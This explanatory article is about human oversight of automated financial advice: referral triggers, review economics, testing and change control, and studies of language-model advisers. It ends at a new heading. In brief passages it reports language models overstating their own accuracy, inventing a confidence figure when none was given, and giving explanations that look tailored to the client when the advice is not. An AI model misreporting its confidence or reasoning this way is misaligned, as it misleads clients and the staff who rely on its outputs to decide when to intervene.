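# Human oversight of automated financial advice and the use of client feedback to correct it

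## How automated financial advice works and where people supervise it

Automated financial advice, often called robo-advice, is personal financial advice that software produces. The client answers questions about age, income, savings and goals, and the software turns the answers into a recommendation, usually a mix of investment funds. The software may follow fixed rules, solve a portfolio equation or run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Staff supervise the service. They decide what the software may recommend, take over some cases, check samples of the advice and can switch the service off. Firms also learn about faults when clients revise their answers, rate the service or complain.

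Supervision matters because a mistake in the software affects every client whose answers trigger it, not just the clients of one human adviser, and possibly before any staff member has read a recommendation. Much of the official detail on how to supervise these services comes from Australia's financial markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), known as RG 255, covers topics from applying for a licence to compensating clients who received bad advice.

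### One client, from questionnaire to review

Ruth, an invented client, is 52 and works in a school office. She has $80,000 in savings and hopes to retire at 67. She also owes $9,000 on a credit card at 21 per cent interest. She fills in a questionnaire for an online service that recommends portfolios of low-cost funds. The questionnaire covers her age, salary, savings and retirement date, but not debt.

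The card costs Ruth about $1,890 a year. No portfolio can guarantee a return of 21 per cent, so she should almost certainly use some of her savings to clear the debt first. Even if every later step works as designed, she will still get poor advice. Real questionnaires have been this limited. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021) quotes staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, who found that some firms "relied on just a few data points" to form their advice.

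To address this, ASIC says providers should tell clients what the advice leaves out. If a tool ignores mortgages, for example, the provider should ask whether clients want advice about repaying one and turn away those who do. A similar question about debt would have helped Ruth. Another process that ASIC considers acceptable would have helped her less. In that example, a client with $7,500 to invest clicks to accept that the tool gives no advice on repaying debt, passes a check that their answers fit the tool's scope, and receives a fund recommendation. This relies on clients to realise that their debt matters, which people who need advice may not do reliably.

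The software uses the answers to build a risk profile, its record of how much investment risk Ruth is willing and able to bear. A careless score can hide the difference between willingness and ability. Suppose the firm marks each out of 10 and adds the marks. Ruth says she would sit calmly through a market fall, so she gets 8 for willingness, but she has little money besides these savings, so she gets 2 for ability. A wealthy but nervous client gets 2 for willingness and 8 for ability. Both total 10 out of 20 and are placed in the "medium" group, although Ruth cannot afford a large loss and the other client could not tolerate one. A more cautious firm would use the lower mark.

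The software then matches the profile to a portfolio. For the medium group it puts half the money in a share fund and half in a bond fund, so Ruth has $40,000 in each. Firms can disagree widely on this match. The Australian newsletter Firstlinks compared seven portfolios shown in a 2016 report by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, with data on how much risk people tolerate. The riskiest had 90 per cent in growth assets, which on risk tolerance alone would suit only about the top 5 per cent of the population. A firm can also build its own interests into the match. SEC staff warned in a 2021 risk alert that clients may suffer if a firm programs its robo-adviser to act on conflicts of interest that raise costs or lower quality.

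The provider then explains the recommendation to the client. In Australia it must give the client a Statement of Advice, which sets out the recommendation. ASIC also expects providers to explain during the process what the advice costs, what it leaves out and why the client is likely to be better off following it, and it does not consider fine print enough. The usual weakness is that the firm writes one text for everyone in a group. Ruth reads that a medium portfolio suits her "moderate" attitude to risk, although neither of her two marks was moderate. The text is clear and polite, but it gives her no reason to go back and correct anything.

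Once Ruth invests, the software keeps her portfolio near its target. Klass and Perelman (2018) explain that the system compares a client's holdings with the intended mix and generates trades to restore it when they drift too far. If Ruth's shares rise by 25 per cent and her bonds stay flat, she has $50,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, or about 56 per cent in shares. A system that allows five percentage points of drift would sell $5,000 of shares and buy bonds. If she paid in $10,000 that week, the system could put it all into bonds and restore the balance without selling anything, which may also save her tax. A wrong price or a badly chosen threshold at this stage does damage quickly, since the same fault can set off trades in thousands of accounts.

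Two years later Ruth loses her job. She can now afford much smaller losses, but the software keeps rebalancing towards a target meant for someone with a salary. A periodic review should catch this, but the *Investor Bulletin* (2020) on robo-advisers, written for American investors, warns that in many cases the client is responsible for updating the information, as with traditional advisers.

### Rules, optimisers and language models

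Ruth's service uses fixed rules to score a client's answers, place the client in a group based on the score, and assign that group's portfolio. The same answers always give the same result, so a bad rule harms everyone who meets its conditions. Two clients whose scores differ by one point can also get very different portfolios if a group boundary falls between them. But a supervisor can read the rules, and one who goes through the questionnaire line by line will probably notice that it doesn't ask about debt.

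A portfolio optimiser replaces the groups with a calculation. It takes estimates of what each investment will earn and how much its value will swing, along with a number for the client's risk aversion, and computes the mix with the best trade-off between return and risk. It typically fails because an input is wrong. If an analyst sets the expected return on shares too high, every client gets too many shares, even though the code is correct. A person who looks only at Ruth's result could miss the error, because 65 per cent in shares looks plausible even when 50 would have been right.

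Language-model advisers fail less predictably. In the most thorough test so far, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about their finances, and kept 952 sets. They gave these to OpenAI's model GPT-5.2, used a second model to turn the replies into numbers, and simulated the lives of people who followed the advice year after year. The advice was good on the broad points. Nearly everyone in the simulation invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion in shares fell with age after 45. Almost all had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, unlike many real people.

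Someone reading a single reply would struggle to see the faults. Recommendations clustered at round numbers, and portfolios drifted with the market instead of returning to a target. After a job loss, the advice led to sharp cuts in spending even for people with enough savings to avoid them, which is roughly Ruth's position in her third year. The advice also recommended higher holdings of diversified share funds for men than for women. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. About a third came from the client's stated sex alone, so the same message led to a higher recommended holding when it appeared to come from a man.

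Choukhmane and colleagues also tried a structured prompt that described the client's position and asked for advice in the client's best interest. This prompt reduced the advice's reliance on round numbers and made spending smoother, but it did not improve rebalancing. A tester who writes careful prompts will therefore probably see better advice than ordinary clients get. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar main results. The study is a limited guide to commercial services because the simulated clients used general-purpose chatbots with no memory of earlier advice and none of the checks that a regulated firm might add.

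A language model has no list of rules for supervisors to read and no short table of inputs for them to check, so they have to judge it by its output across many clients and many ways of phrasing a question.

### What the firm owes the client

Suitability is how well a recommendation fits the client's goals, finances, knowledge and tolerance for loss. The half-and-half portfolio is unsuitable for Ruth because it doesn't account for her debt and small reserves.

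The duty to act in the client's interest goes further than suitability. Suppose two share funds would suit a client equally well, but one charges 0.1 per cent a year and the other charges 1 per cent and earns the firm a commission. On $80,000, the fees are $80 and $800 a year. Either fund might pass a narrow suitability test, but a firm that recommends the more expensive one for the commission puts its own interests ahead of the client's. In American law, this duty is called a fiduciary duty, and advisers registered with the SEC owe it to their clients. Australian law has a "best interests duty", with related obligations to give appropriate advice, to warn the client when that advice rests on incomplete information, and to put the client's interests ahead of the firm's.

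In Australia these obligations apply only to personal advice, which ASIC distinguishes from general advice using two invented companies. TechCorp's app offers everyone the same four model portfolios and collects no personal information, so it gives general advice. Digital X asks clients about their finances and goals, and its algorithm picks a fund portfolio for each of them, so it gives personal advice. Advice also counts as personal if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered their circumstances, so the obligations still apply to a firm that collects a client's details and ignores them. If no individual gives the advice, the obligations fall on the company or other legal person that offers it through the software.

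### Where a person can act

People can act at five points on Ruth's path. The earliest is design, when whoever wrote the questionnaire could have added a question about debt. That one change would have helped every client like her.

The next check is approval before delivery, when an adviser reads the draft recommendation and can override it by changing or rejecting it. This protects Ruth only if the adviser thinks to ask about something not shown on the screen.

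Referral means passing the client or the recommendation to a person. ASIC gives the example of XYZ Planning, a fictional firm with a hybrid service, in which software does part of the work and a human adviser deals with the client. When a client using XYZ's pension advice tool turns out to have slightly complicated circumstances, the tool stops and alerts an adviser, who can see the answers already entered. The adviser checks them with the client, fills the gaps and gives the advice, and from then on carries the legal duty for it.

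In later review, a qualified person reads a sample of recommendations after clients have received them and judges whether they were sound. If Ruth's file is in the sample, the reviewer may spot the problem, but Ruth may already have invested by then, and the firm would have to remedy her situation as well as fix the questionnaire.

The last resort is to suspend the advice. ASIC expects firms to be able to do this when they find an error likely to cause clients a loss or break the law, and to keep the advice suspended until they have fixed the error.

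These points clarify two terms that firms often use loosely. A service has a human in the loop when a person must approve a recommendation, or can change it, before the client receives it. Approval before delivery meets this definition, as does referral, but only for the clients the firm refers. A service has a human on the loop when advice goes out without individual approval but people monitor the system and can stop it, through later review and the power to shut it down. Careful design alone provides neither, because nobody is watching once the service is live. One service can work both ways, with an adviser handling Ruth's case while her neighbour's advice goes out without individual approval.

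Some services make a trade only after the client approves it. This lets the client refuse, but it is a limited form of human control. When clients seek advice because they are unsure what to do, their approval is weak evidence that the recommendation was right.

### The range of services in 2026

Hybrid services are well established. The American fund company Vanguard has run one since 2015. Australian pension funds use narrower tools, in which software gives personal advice on a single issue. Money Management's *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?* names Rest and UniSuper among the funds that use them. The advice these tools give is regulated and subject to the best interests duty.

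Some firms give regulated advice with no human advisers. M1, an American investing app, launched M1 Advisor on 6 October 2026 through an affiliate registered with the SEC. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the service runs on language models from outside suppliers and that nobody on the staff reviews accounts client by client. M1 Advisor cannot place trades. M1's founder, Brian Barnes, says the company tests each new model before release and monitors it afterwards, so in the terms above, people are at most on the loop. Two start-ups, Astor and Era, also use AI in place of human advisers, and another firm, Range, plans to replace its human advisers with AI.

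ChatGPT's finance tools can look much the same to a user but have a different legal standing. OpenAI released them to American subscribers on its Pro plan on 15 May 2026 and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan by 25 June. Users link their bank and investment accounts, and ChatGPT can then draw on their balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot change anything in the accounts. If Ruth linked her credit card, ChatGPT could include it, which her questionnaire did not. But OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the product as "not a replacement for professional financial advice". Unlike a human adviser, ChatGPT has no legal obligation to act in the client's best interest, as The Next Web pointed out. Anthropic began testing a similar tool for its Claude models in November 2026. Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* reports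 that this tool also has read-only access and that Anthropic says it did not design it to give investment advice.

Tests of these general models have produced different results. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals on a benchmark of hard personal finance tasks, and the default model scored 79 out of 100. Cohen cites research by Saturn, a technology company that serves financial advisers, in which mainstream models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57 per cent of cases. The two figures measure different things, and both companies have a commercial interest in the results.

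Charley, the AI assistant of the American broker Charles Schwab, shows that a regulated firm can offer a chatbot without giving advice through it. Schwab announced Charley on 30 September 2026 and began a phased release in October. At launch, clients can use it to look up balances and tax documents, get market quotes, add a beneficiary, set alerts and reach a customer service representative (Charles Schwab, 2026). The list doesn't include portfolio recommendations, so on that description Charley is a service assistant, not an adviser. This may soon change. *ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice By Linking to Clients' Bank Accounts*, published by The Daily Upside, reported that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in May that the firm could soon use AI to serve clients with less than $1 million.

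### RG 255, a guide from an earlier generation

ASIC wrote RG 255 for services like Ruth's. The guide details how a firm can comply with existing Australian law, which treats advice the same way whether a person or a program delivers it. ASIC uses "must" for legal duties and "should" or "expect" for steps it thinks a firm would normally take. Those steps include documenting each algorithm's purpose and design, writing a test plan, keeping records of changes for seven years and regularly reviewing a sample of advice. American guidance from the same year is more general. FINRA's *Report on Digital Investment Advice* (2016) covers similar topics, from governance to rebalancing, but mainly restates existing rules for brokers and describes practices that FINRA found effective.

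Paul Resnik, a co-founder of FinaMetrica, complained in Money Management's *ASIC robo guidance not adequate* that a firm needed only one person who understood the algorithm and one who could review the advice, and that the same person could do both jobs. He described ASIC's guide correctly, though it adds that larger and more complex businesses will need more people. FinaMetrica sells risk questionnaires, so Resnik had an interest in stricter standards for risk profiling.

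ASIC has since made only minor updates to the guide, in 2021 and 2022, on matters such as fees and breach reporting, and none of them deals with language models. The most dated part is what ASIC expects staff to understand. A firm may buy its software from someone else and need not understand the code, but it must have people who understand "the rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm. That is reasonable for a decision tree. With a language model from an outside supplier, staff can know the rules they have placed around the model, but nobody can write out the rules inside it. The expectations about sampling advice and suspending a faulty service apply much better to language models, since a reviewer can recognise a bad recommendation without knowing how the software produced it.

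## Deciding which clients and recommendations go to a person

Few automated services can afford to have an adviser read every recommendation, so the firm has to decide in advance which cases the software will hand over. ASIC calls this "triage" and expects every provider of limited-scope advice to have a robust process for it. A firm can open the tool only to clients with certain characteristics, or let everyone start and test at several points whether the advice still suits them. A hybrid service can pass the clients it filters out to an adviser, but a firm without advisers can only turn them away.

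### What sets off a referral

Suppose Ruth's provider has added the missing question about debt and now employs advisers. The software first checks whether it can give the advice she needs. Ruth reports her credit card debt and asks for advice on repaying it. The software can't give that advice, so it should refer her to an adviser before it recommends any fund.

The software also compares Ruth's answers with one another. If she says she may need all her savings within a year, and later says she won't touch them until she is 67, at least one answer is wrong. ASIC accepts three responses to a contradiction: the tool can explain the problem and let the client change an answer, staff can contact the client, or the tool can filter the client out.

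Other clients give consistent answers but have circumstances that the designers never planned for, such as a divorce in progress, property abroad or a disabled adult child to support. The designers have to think of such cases beforehand, because a questionnaire that never mentions divorce will not detect one.

A firm can require an adviser to approve recommended actions that are hard to reverse, whatever the client's answers. A client can easily undo a $2,000 switch between two funds, but may be unable to restore a pension after cashing it in or reverse a share sale that brings a large tax bill.

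Low confidence is another reason to refer a case to a person. In a service with fixed rules, a client who scores one point from a group boundary is a doubtful case, since she might fall into the other group if she answered again next week. A language model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and the firm can refer cases where that estimate is below a chosen level.

Clients can show signs of distress at any stage. If a client writes during a market fall that she can't sleep and wants to sell everything, she probably needs to talk to a person more than she needs a new portfolio.

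Finally, a client may ask for a person. A directive published by the Council of the EU (2023) gives consumers who use a financial firm's online tools a right to obtain human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A European Parliament summary names robo-advice and chatbots among those tools. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms*. The right may not cover every investment service, because other EU laws take precedence over the directive where they have their own rules on explaining a particular financial service.

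ASIC warns firms that it is more likely to scrutinise a service that gives advice to every client and filters none out.

### When a review is worth its cost

These triggers leave open how cautious to be. A simple rule is to refer a case when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation contains a serious error, L is the loss the error would cause, d is the chance that the reviewer catches and fixes it, and c is the cost of the review.

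Suppose a recommendation has a 2 per cent chance of an error that would cost the client $3,000. A reviewer would catch and fix the error 70 per cent of the time, and the review costs $30. The expected saving is 0.02 × $3,000 × 0.7 = $42, so the firm should refer the case. If the chance of error is only 1 per cent, the expected saving is $21 and the firm should not refer it. The break-even chance of error is c ÷ (L × d), where c is the cost of the review, L is the client's loss and d is the chance that the reviewer catches and fixes the error. Here it is about 1.4 per cent.

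Researchers who study software that can defer to people use the same reasoning. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general rule that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a version for a language model that can act alone or pass a decision to a person. They treat the person's decision as correct by definition, which means setting d at 1. With the figures above, the model should then refer any case with more than a 1 per cent chance of error. That cut-off should be higher when the reviewer is less reliable.

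The rule also ignores that reviewers can spoil sound advice. Suppose they wrongly change 3 per cent of good recommendations, at a cost of $500 each time. In the 2 per cent example, this cuts the expected saving from $42 to about $27, which is less than the $30 cost of the review. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a similar problem in computer security, with analysts who correctly recognise 90 per cent of real attacks. When the modelled analysts went from checking 12 per cent of alerts to checking all of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent. But the share of real attacks that the whole system caught also fell, from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent, because the analysts dismissed some real attacks.

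### What the rule leaves out

Because the rule counts losses in dollars, it directs advisers' time towards wealthier clients. An error worth 2 per cent of a portfolio costs Ruth $1,600 and costs a client with $800,000 ten times as much. With p at 2 per cent and d at 0.7, the expected saving from a review is about $22 for Ruth and $224 for the other client. If a review costs $30, the firm would refer only the wealthier client, even though Ruth has little else to live on. A firm can give extra weight to losses that fall on people with small reserves. Counting Ruth's loss double would raise her figure to about $45, which is enough to send her to an adviser. The right weight can't be derived from data, so a named manager should choose it and be able to defend it.

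The rule also assumes that a reviewer is available for every case. Suppose the triggers send 1,000 cases a month to a team with 390 hours to review them, and a careful review takes half an hour. The team can review 780 cases carefully or rush through all 1,000 in about 23 minutes each. If every case resembles the 2 per cent example, 780 careful reviews save $32,760. If rushing halves d to 0.35, 1,000 rushed reviews save only $21,000. Rushing would be better only if d stayed above about 0.55. It is usually safer to rank cases by expected saving, raise the threshold until the workload fits, and decide openly whether the remaining clients wait or receive their advice without review.

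Firms may not know p well enough to apply the rule precisely. In the example, the decision changes at a value of p between 1 and 2 per cent. If a firm checks 500 similar recommendations and finds five serious errors, its best estimate of p is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 2.3 per cent.

The value of d is just as uncertain and probably differs between kinds of error. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, had to assume that analysts stop 85 per cent of the fraudulent payments they review when a criminal has taken over the account, but 55 per cent when the criminal has talked the customer into paying. It also assumed a typical review time of six minutes, for which it found no public source. An advice firm would have to measure d for its own reviewers by giving them files with known faults.

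### Letting a language model decide

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models can judge when to involve a person. They gave eight models descriptions of real cases, such as loan applications, and asked them to predict what people had decided. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a person. In most runs, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, so the researchers could see how each model responded as that accuracy rose.

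The models had very different cut-offs. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B tended to act alone once accuracy passed about 55 per cent, while four others escalated at least half the time until accuracy was above 90 per cent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its cut-off. A firm that switches models could therefore change its referral rate sharply without editing its written policy.

Most models also overestimated their accuracy. Their implied estimates were too high in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80 per cent against a true accuracy of 78 per cent, but they were 38 points too low for one type of loan case and 27 points too high for one type of online comment.

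Instructions helped some models. The researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means it should escalate whenever accuracy is below 75 per cent. Its share of correct choices rose from 65 to 76 per cent, and to 87 per cent when it also reasoned for longer. Training worked better. After training on worked examples of how to weigh wrong answers against escalation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which its training did not cover.

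But the prompts in those tests stated the accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. With errors penalised four times as heavily as escalation, it then chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate p. A financial firm should therefore take p from measured errors on similar cases, not from the model's stated confidence. The study is also a limited guide to financial advice, because "correct" on a loan meant matching the lender's recorded decision, which may have been a poor one, and most of the models were small or old.

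### Errors that nothing flags

The hardest cases are those like Ruth's, where the original questionnaire didn't ask about debt. Her answers were therefore consistent, her score was ordinary and the recommendation looked routine, so the software would have put p close to zero. Lowering the threshold a little wouldn't have sent her case to an adviser, and since no adviser read cases like hers, the firm had no easy way to learn that its estimate was wrong.

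The best protection is to have people review a small random share of the cases that set off no trigger. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) bases a system for fraud checks on this idea. The software decides alone only in score ranges where recent random audits support it, and analysts decide the rest. An advice firm that copied this would begin with people reading every recommendation and automate one group of clients at a time. Its audits would have to rely more on reviewers' judgement than on results, because bad investment advice can take years to show up as a loss.

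### Clients who learn to pass

A filter also fails when clients work out which answers get them through. Binance Australia Derivatives, part of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, let applicants for "sophisticated investor" status retake a multiple-choice quiz until they passed. According to ASIC's *Binance Australia Derivatives ordered to pay $10 million penalty for onboarding failures* (2026), the firm wrongly classified 524 ordinary clients, more than 85 per cent of its Australian customers, over nine months. It classified 460 of them as sophisticated investors. The 524 clients lost A$8.66 million on trades and paid A$3.89 million in fees. Senior compliance staff were supposed to check applications but did so poorly. The case was about access to risky products rather than advice, but an advice client who wants a quick answer has a similar reason to try again.

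Weak screening is common in that market. ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) describes tests of the sign-up process at 48 firms that sell contracts for difference, which are high-risk bets on price movements. Many questionnaires asked clients to certify that they were suitable or steered them towards the right answer, and in some, no answer would stop an application. ASIC also found that firms failed to use data they already held to exclude clients (HSF Kramer, 2026). During ASIC's review, 44 firms improved their questionnaires.

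A screening test may turn a few clients away and still not work. ASIC (2023) sued the trading platform eToro, alleging that its screening test was very hard to fail because clients could change their answers without limit and received prompts when they chose a failing one. Blockworks' *Australian regulator sues eToro over crypto-related CFDs* reports the allegation that the test excluded 8 per cent of retail clients at first and 6 per cent later. As of January, ASIC (2026) listed no outcome for the case.

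Mondaq's *Retail client questionnaires* suggests making clients wait before another attempt, withholding the reasons for a rejection and asking for documents that support a changed answer. These measures are in tension with ASIC's guidance on contradictory answers, which allows a tool to point out the contradiction and invite a correction. Ruth may simply have mistyped. A reasonable compromise is for the tool to let her correct the answer, keep both versions, and refer her to a person if the change would turn a rejection into a recommendation.

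### What the adviser needs at handover

The adviser in ASIC's XYZ Planning example starts from the client's own answers. Those answers are a sound minimum, but they don't include the reason for the referral. An adviser who has to guess that reason may spend time on the wrong part of the case.

A useful note on Ruth might read: "Owes $9,000 at 21 per cent and wants advice on repaying it. Changed 'may need savings within a year' to 'not before 67'. No recommendation given, no trades placed." If the software has drafted a recommendation, the adviser also needs to see the draft and the answers that produced it. The firm might show the draft only after the adviser has formed a view, to limit automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking). The adviser also needs the authority to stop a pending trade and enough time to ask about anything the questionnaire didn't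 cover.

If good notes cut the cost of a review from $30 to $20, the case with a 1 per cent chance of error becomes worth referring, because its expected saving is $21.

### Citi Sky's rule

Citi Sky is the American bank's AI assistant for wealth clients. Citi (2026) announced it on 22 April and planned a phased release to its Citigold customers from the summer. Joe Bonanno, Citi's head of wealth intelligence, said in The Daily Upside's *The AI Chatbots Are Coming for Wealth Management* that Citi designed Sky to encourage clients to speak to an adviser when a question involves "nuanced trade-offs", a major financial change or a need for tailored recommendations.

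This covers complicated circumstances and large decisions, and in principle it keeps Sky from giving most personal advice. That limit may be hard to maintain, because an answer matched to a client's goals is already close to a tailored recommendation. Banking Dive reports that Sky's first version looks up holdings, reminds clients about maturing deposits and shares the bank's research, but also that Citi's controls match each response to the client's goals and needs.

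Bonanno's rule gives no thresholds and doesn't cover contradictory answers or low confidence. It is also weaker than ASIC's example, in which the tool stops and an adviser contacts the client, because Sky only encourages clients to call an adviser, and they can ignore the suggestion and carry on. Citi also has a commercial interest in these conversations. Bonanno told Banking Dive that the information Sky collects about clients will help advisers sell them more products.

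Citi's approach to distress differs most from the triggers above. Bonanno said Sky can see a client's reaction to portfolio news and say something to put the client at ease. The Daily Upside suggests that such tools could take some of the calls advisers get from worried clients on volatile days, when the right advice is often to do nothing. That could help a client who is awake at midnight and can't reach an adviser. But a worried client may have lost a job, as Ruth did, and reassurance from the software could keep the client from telling anyone.

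## Testing the system and controlling changes to it

Referral rules are part of the software, so one typing mistake can make a rule fail for many clients at once. Suppose Ruth's provider decides to send every client with more than $2,000 of credit card debt to an adviser, but a programmer types $20,000. Ruth, who owes $9,000, gets a fund recommendation instead of a referral, and the staff notice nothing unusual. RG 255 describes controls that should catch such mistakes, though ASIC lets their extent vary with the size and complexity of the business.

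### ASIC's controls in working order

ASIC expects at least one person in the firm to understand the rules behind the advice and their risks. Without such a person, a firm can use rules that work exactly as written but are still wrong. For example, someone who understands why card debt matters would ask whether the new rule on card debt should also cover payday loans.

The firm then writes a design document that sets out the algorithm's purpose, scope and design, including any decision trees. Without it, a tester who sees the system make a recommendation to a client with $1,900 of card debt can't tell whether that is intended or a fault. A programmer who joins later might also delete a rule because its purpose isn't obvious.

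The next step is a written test strategy that covers the planned tests, the test cases, the results and the repair of any defects. The strategy prevents a firm from testing only what its programmers think of, or from launching with a known defect because everyone assumed someone else had fixed it. ASIC expects robust testing before the first client receives advice and regularly afterwards.

Access control limits who can alter the algorithm, which protects clients from hackers and from employees who might swap a cheap fund for one that pays a commission. The more common danger is probably a well-meaning programmer who corrects the live system without testing the change.

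Firms should also be able to describe every change to an algorithm over the past seven years, and ASIC suggests storing the old versions. If the $20,000 mistake was live from 3 March to 9 June, the firm can find those dates in these records. The firm also needs the clients' answers to find those who owed between $2,000 and $20,000. Australian law separately requires firms to keep, for seven years, records that show how they met the best interests duty.

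Software can become wrong even if nobody changes it. If the government lowers the limit on tax-favoured pension contributions, a tool that still uses the old limit will recommend payments that lead to a tax bill. Firms should therefore review their algorithms when the law or the markets change.

Before release, someone signs off that the firm has followed these steps. This stops a manager who has promised a launch date from releasing a version before the tests have finished. ASIC doesn't specify who should sign, but programmers shouldn't approve their own changes, because someone who mistyped $2,000 as $20,000 probably believes they entered the right figure.

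### Four kinds of test

RG 255 leaves the choice of tests to the firm. A known-answer test compares the software's result with one a person has worked out by hand. When Ruth's portfolio drifted to $50,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, the right trade was to sell $5,000 of shares. If the software sells $10,000, it has probably used the gap between the two holdings as the amount to move. Such tests suit arithmetic and fixed rules, but they are less useful for checking how much the software recommends Ruth hold in shares, because competent advisers would disagree about the right amount.

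A boundary test tries values on and around a cut-off. For the debt rule, a tester enters $1,999, $2,000 and $2,001, and only the client who owes $2,001 should go to an adviser. This test would have exposed the $20,000 mistake at once. It also catches the error of writing "at least" instead of "more than", which affects only clients who owe exactly $2,000. Extreme and empty answers need testing too. A client who enters 67 as both her age and her retirement age has zero years left to invest, and a formula that divides by the number of years left will fail.

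A third test changes one fact about a client and holds the rest fixed. If the tester adds $60,000 to Ruth's bank balance, she can bear a larger loss, so her recommended percentage in shares should rise or stay the same. If it falls, something is wrong, even though nobody can say exactly what the percentage should be. If the tester changes only her sex, a simple fund recommendation should not change.

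This test could even have revealed the gap in Ruth's original questionnaire, if the tester had started with a written description of a client rather than the form. Two women who differed only in a $9,000 credit card debt would have received the same advice, because the form had nowhere to enter the debt.

The fourth test is to enter the same case repeatedly. Software with fixed rules should give Ruth the same portfolio every time, so any difference is a fault. If a language model recommends 50 per cent in shares on one run and 62 per cent on the next, the difference on her $80,000 is $9,600.

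### Why language models need more

Choukhmane and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-5.2 by running each survey respondent's prompt through their whole process five times. For the median respondent, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, was 6.5 percentage points for the recommended holding of shares and $3,220 for yearly spending. On Ruth's savings, 6.5 points is $5,200. The step that turned the advice into numbers accounted for little of this variation, since repeating only that step gave standard deviations of 1.6 points and $335.

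Variation on this scale makes the one-fact test much harder to run. In the same study, labelling a prompt as a woman's lowered the recommended holding of diversified share funds by 0.54 points. A firm that ran Ruth's prompt once as a woman and once as a man would learn almost nothing about such a gap. If its service varied by 6.5 points from run to run, the firm would need roughly 1,200 runs under each label to distinguish a gap of 0.54 points from chance.

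A supplier can also change the model. The firm should stay on one version, if the supplier allows this, and rerun every test before it moves to another. It should control changes to the instructions it sends with each client's question in the same way, since changing a sentence can alter the advice as much as changing a rule. Storing old versions for seven years is harder, because a firm that rents a model usually can't keep a copy of it, but it can keep the version's name, the instructions, the client's messages and the replies.

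Explanations can also mislead. If someone asks a language model why Ruth should hold half her money in shares, it can write a sensible paragraph about her age, job and retirement date even if changing those facts would not change the recommendation.

### Which client facts drive the advice

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested how much of a client's profile affects the advice. They invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and to explain the choice. Age, income, savings, debt and number of dependants varied almost independently across the clients. Among real people these traits are correlated, which makes it hard to separate the effect of income from the effect of age.

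The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's facts, and calculated each fact's share of the predictive weight. This table gives the share for the client's stated risk tolerance, as a percentage. "Search" means the model had to search the web before it answered.

| Model | Shares | Shares, with search | Bonds | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
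| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 80.8 | 74.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5 | 62.5 | 38.9 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 51.1 | 51.9 | below 29.8 |

GPT-5.4 gave the most weight, 29.8 per cent, to the client's liquid assets when recommending how much cash to hold. A firm that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would therefore change what determines its clients' cash holdings, even if it kept its instructions the same.

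Ross and Lo also summarised concentration in one number. They squared each fact's share of the weight, s, and added the squares:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here k is the number of facts. Ten equally important facts give 0.1, and a single fact that decides everything gives 1. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares. The statistical model explained about 88 per cent of the variation in those holdings, so the weights are a fair description of what GPT-4o did. The weights mean little where the statistical model predicts poorly.

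The explanations were a poor guide to how personal the advice was. Two other language models compared explanations written with and without a web search, for 100 clients per model. For GPT-5.4 Nano, they judged the explanation written after a search better tailored to the client 87 per cent of the time. Yet searching made Nano's portfolios more alike across all the clients, raising their average similarity from 0.33 to 0.42, where 1 means identical. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, but the contrast is large.

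A reviewer who reads one file at a time will miss this fault. Suppose Ruth says she would stay calm in a market fall, and the model recommends mostly shares and mentions her age and job. Every sentence in the recommendation may be true. The firm can find the fault only by comparing her recommendation with those of many clients who gave the same answer about risk but have far more or far less money in reserve.

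Relying heavily on one fact can be reasonable. For tax-favoured accounts, GPT-4o relied mainly on whether the client had an education goal, which is sensible when one of the products is a college savings plan. Relying on risk tolerance is more disputed. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues found 32 models relying heavily on it and considered this broadly appropriate under portfolio theory. Ross and Lo object that people overstate their tolerance in rising markets, and that suitability also depends on whether a client can afford a loss. They are right about clients like Ruth, who scores 8 out of 10 for willingness to take risk but 2 for ability.

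A firm can't use the table to find faults in its own product, because its model, instructions and risk limits will differ from those in the study. The weights also depend on the test clients, who could include unlikely people such as a 25-year-old with $8 million in savings and an income of $15,000. The study had no human advisers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much weight a good adviser would put on stated tolerance. The method is more useful to a firm than the numbers. The firm needs only a large set of invented clients and a prior decision about which facts should matter for each product, and it can run the test without access to the inside of the model.

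### Following the advice for a lifetime

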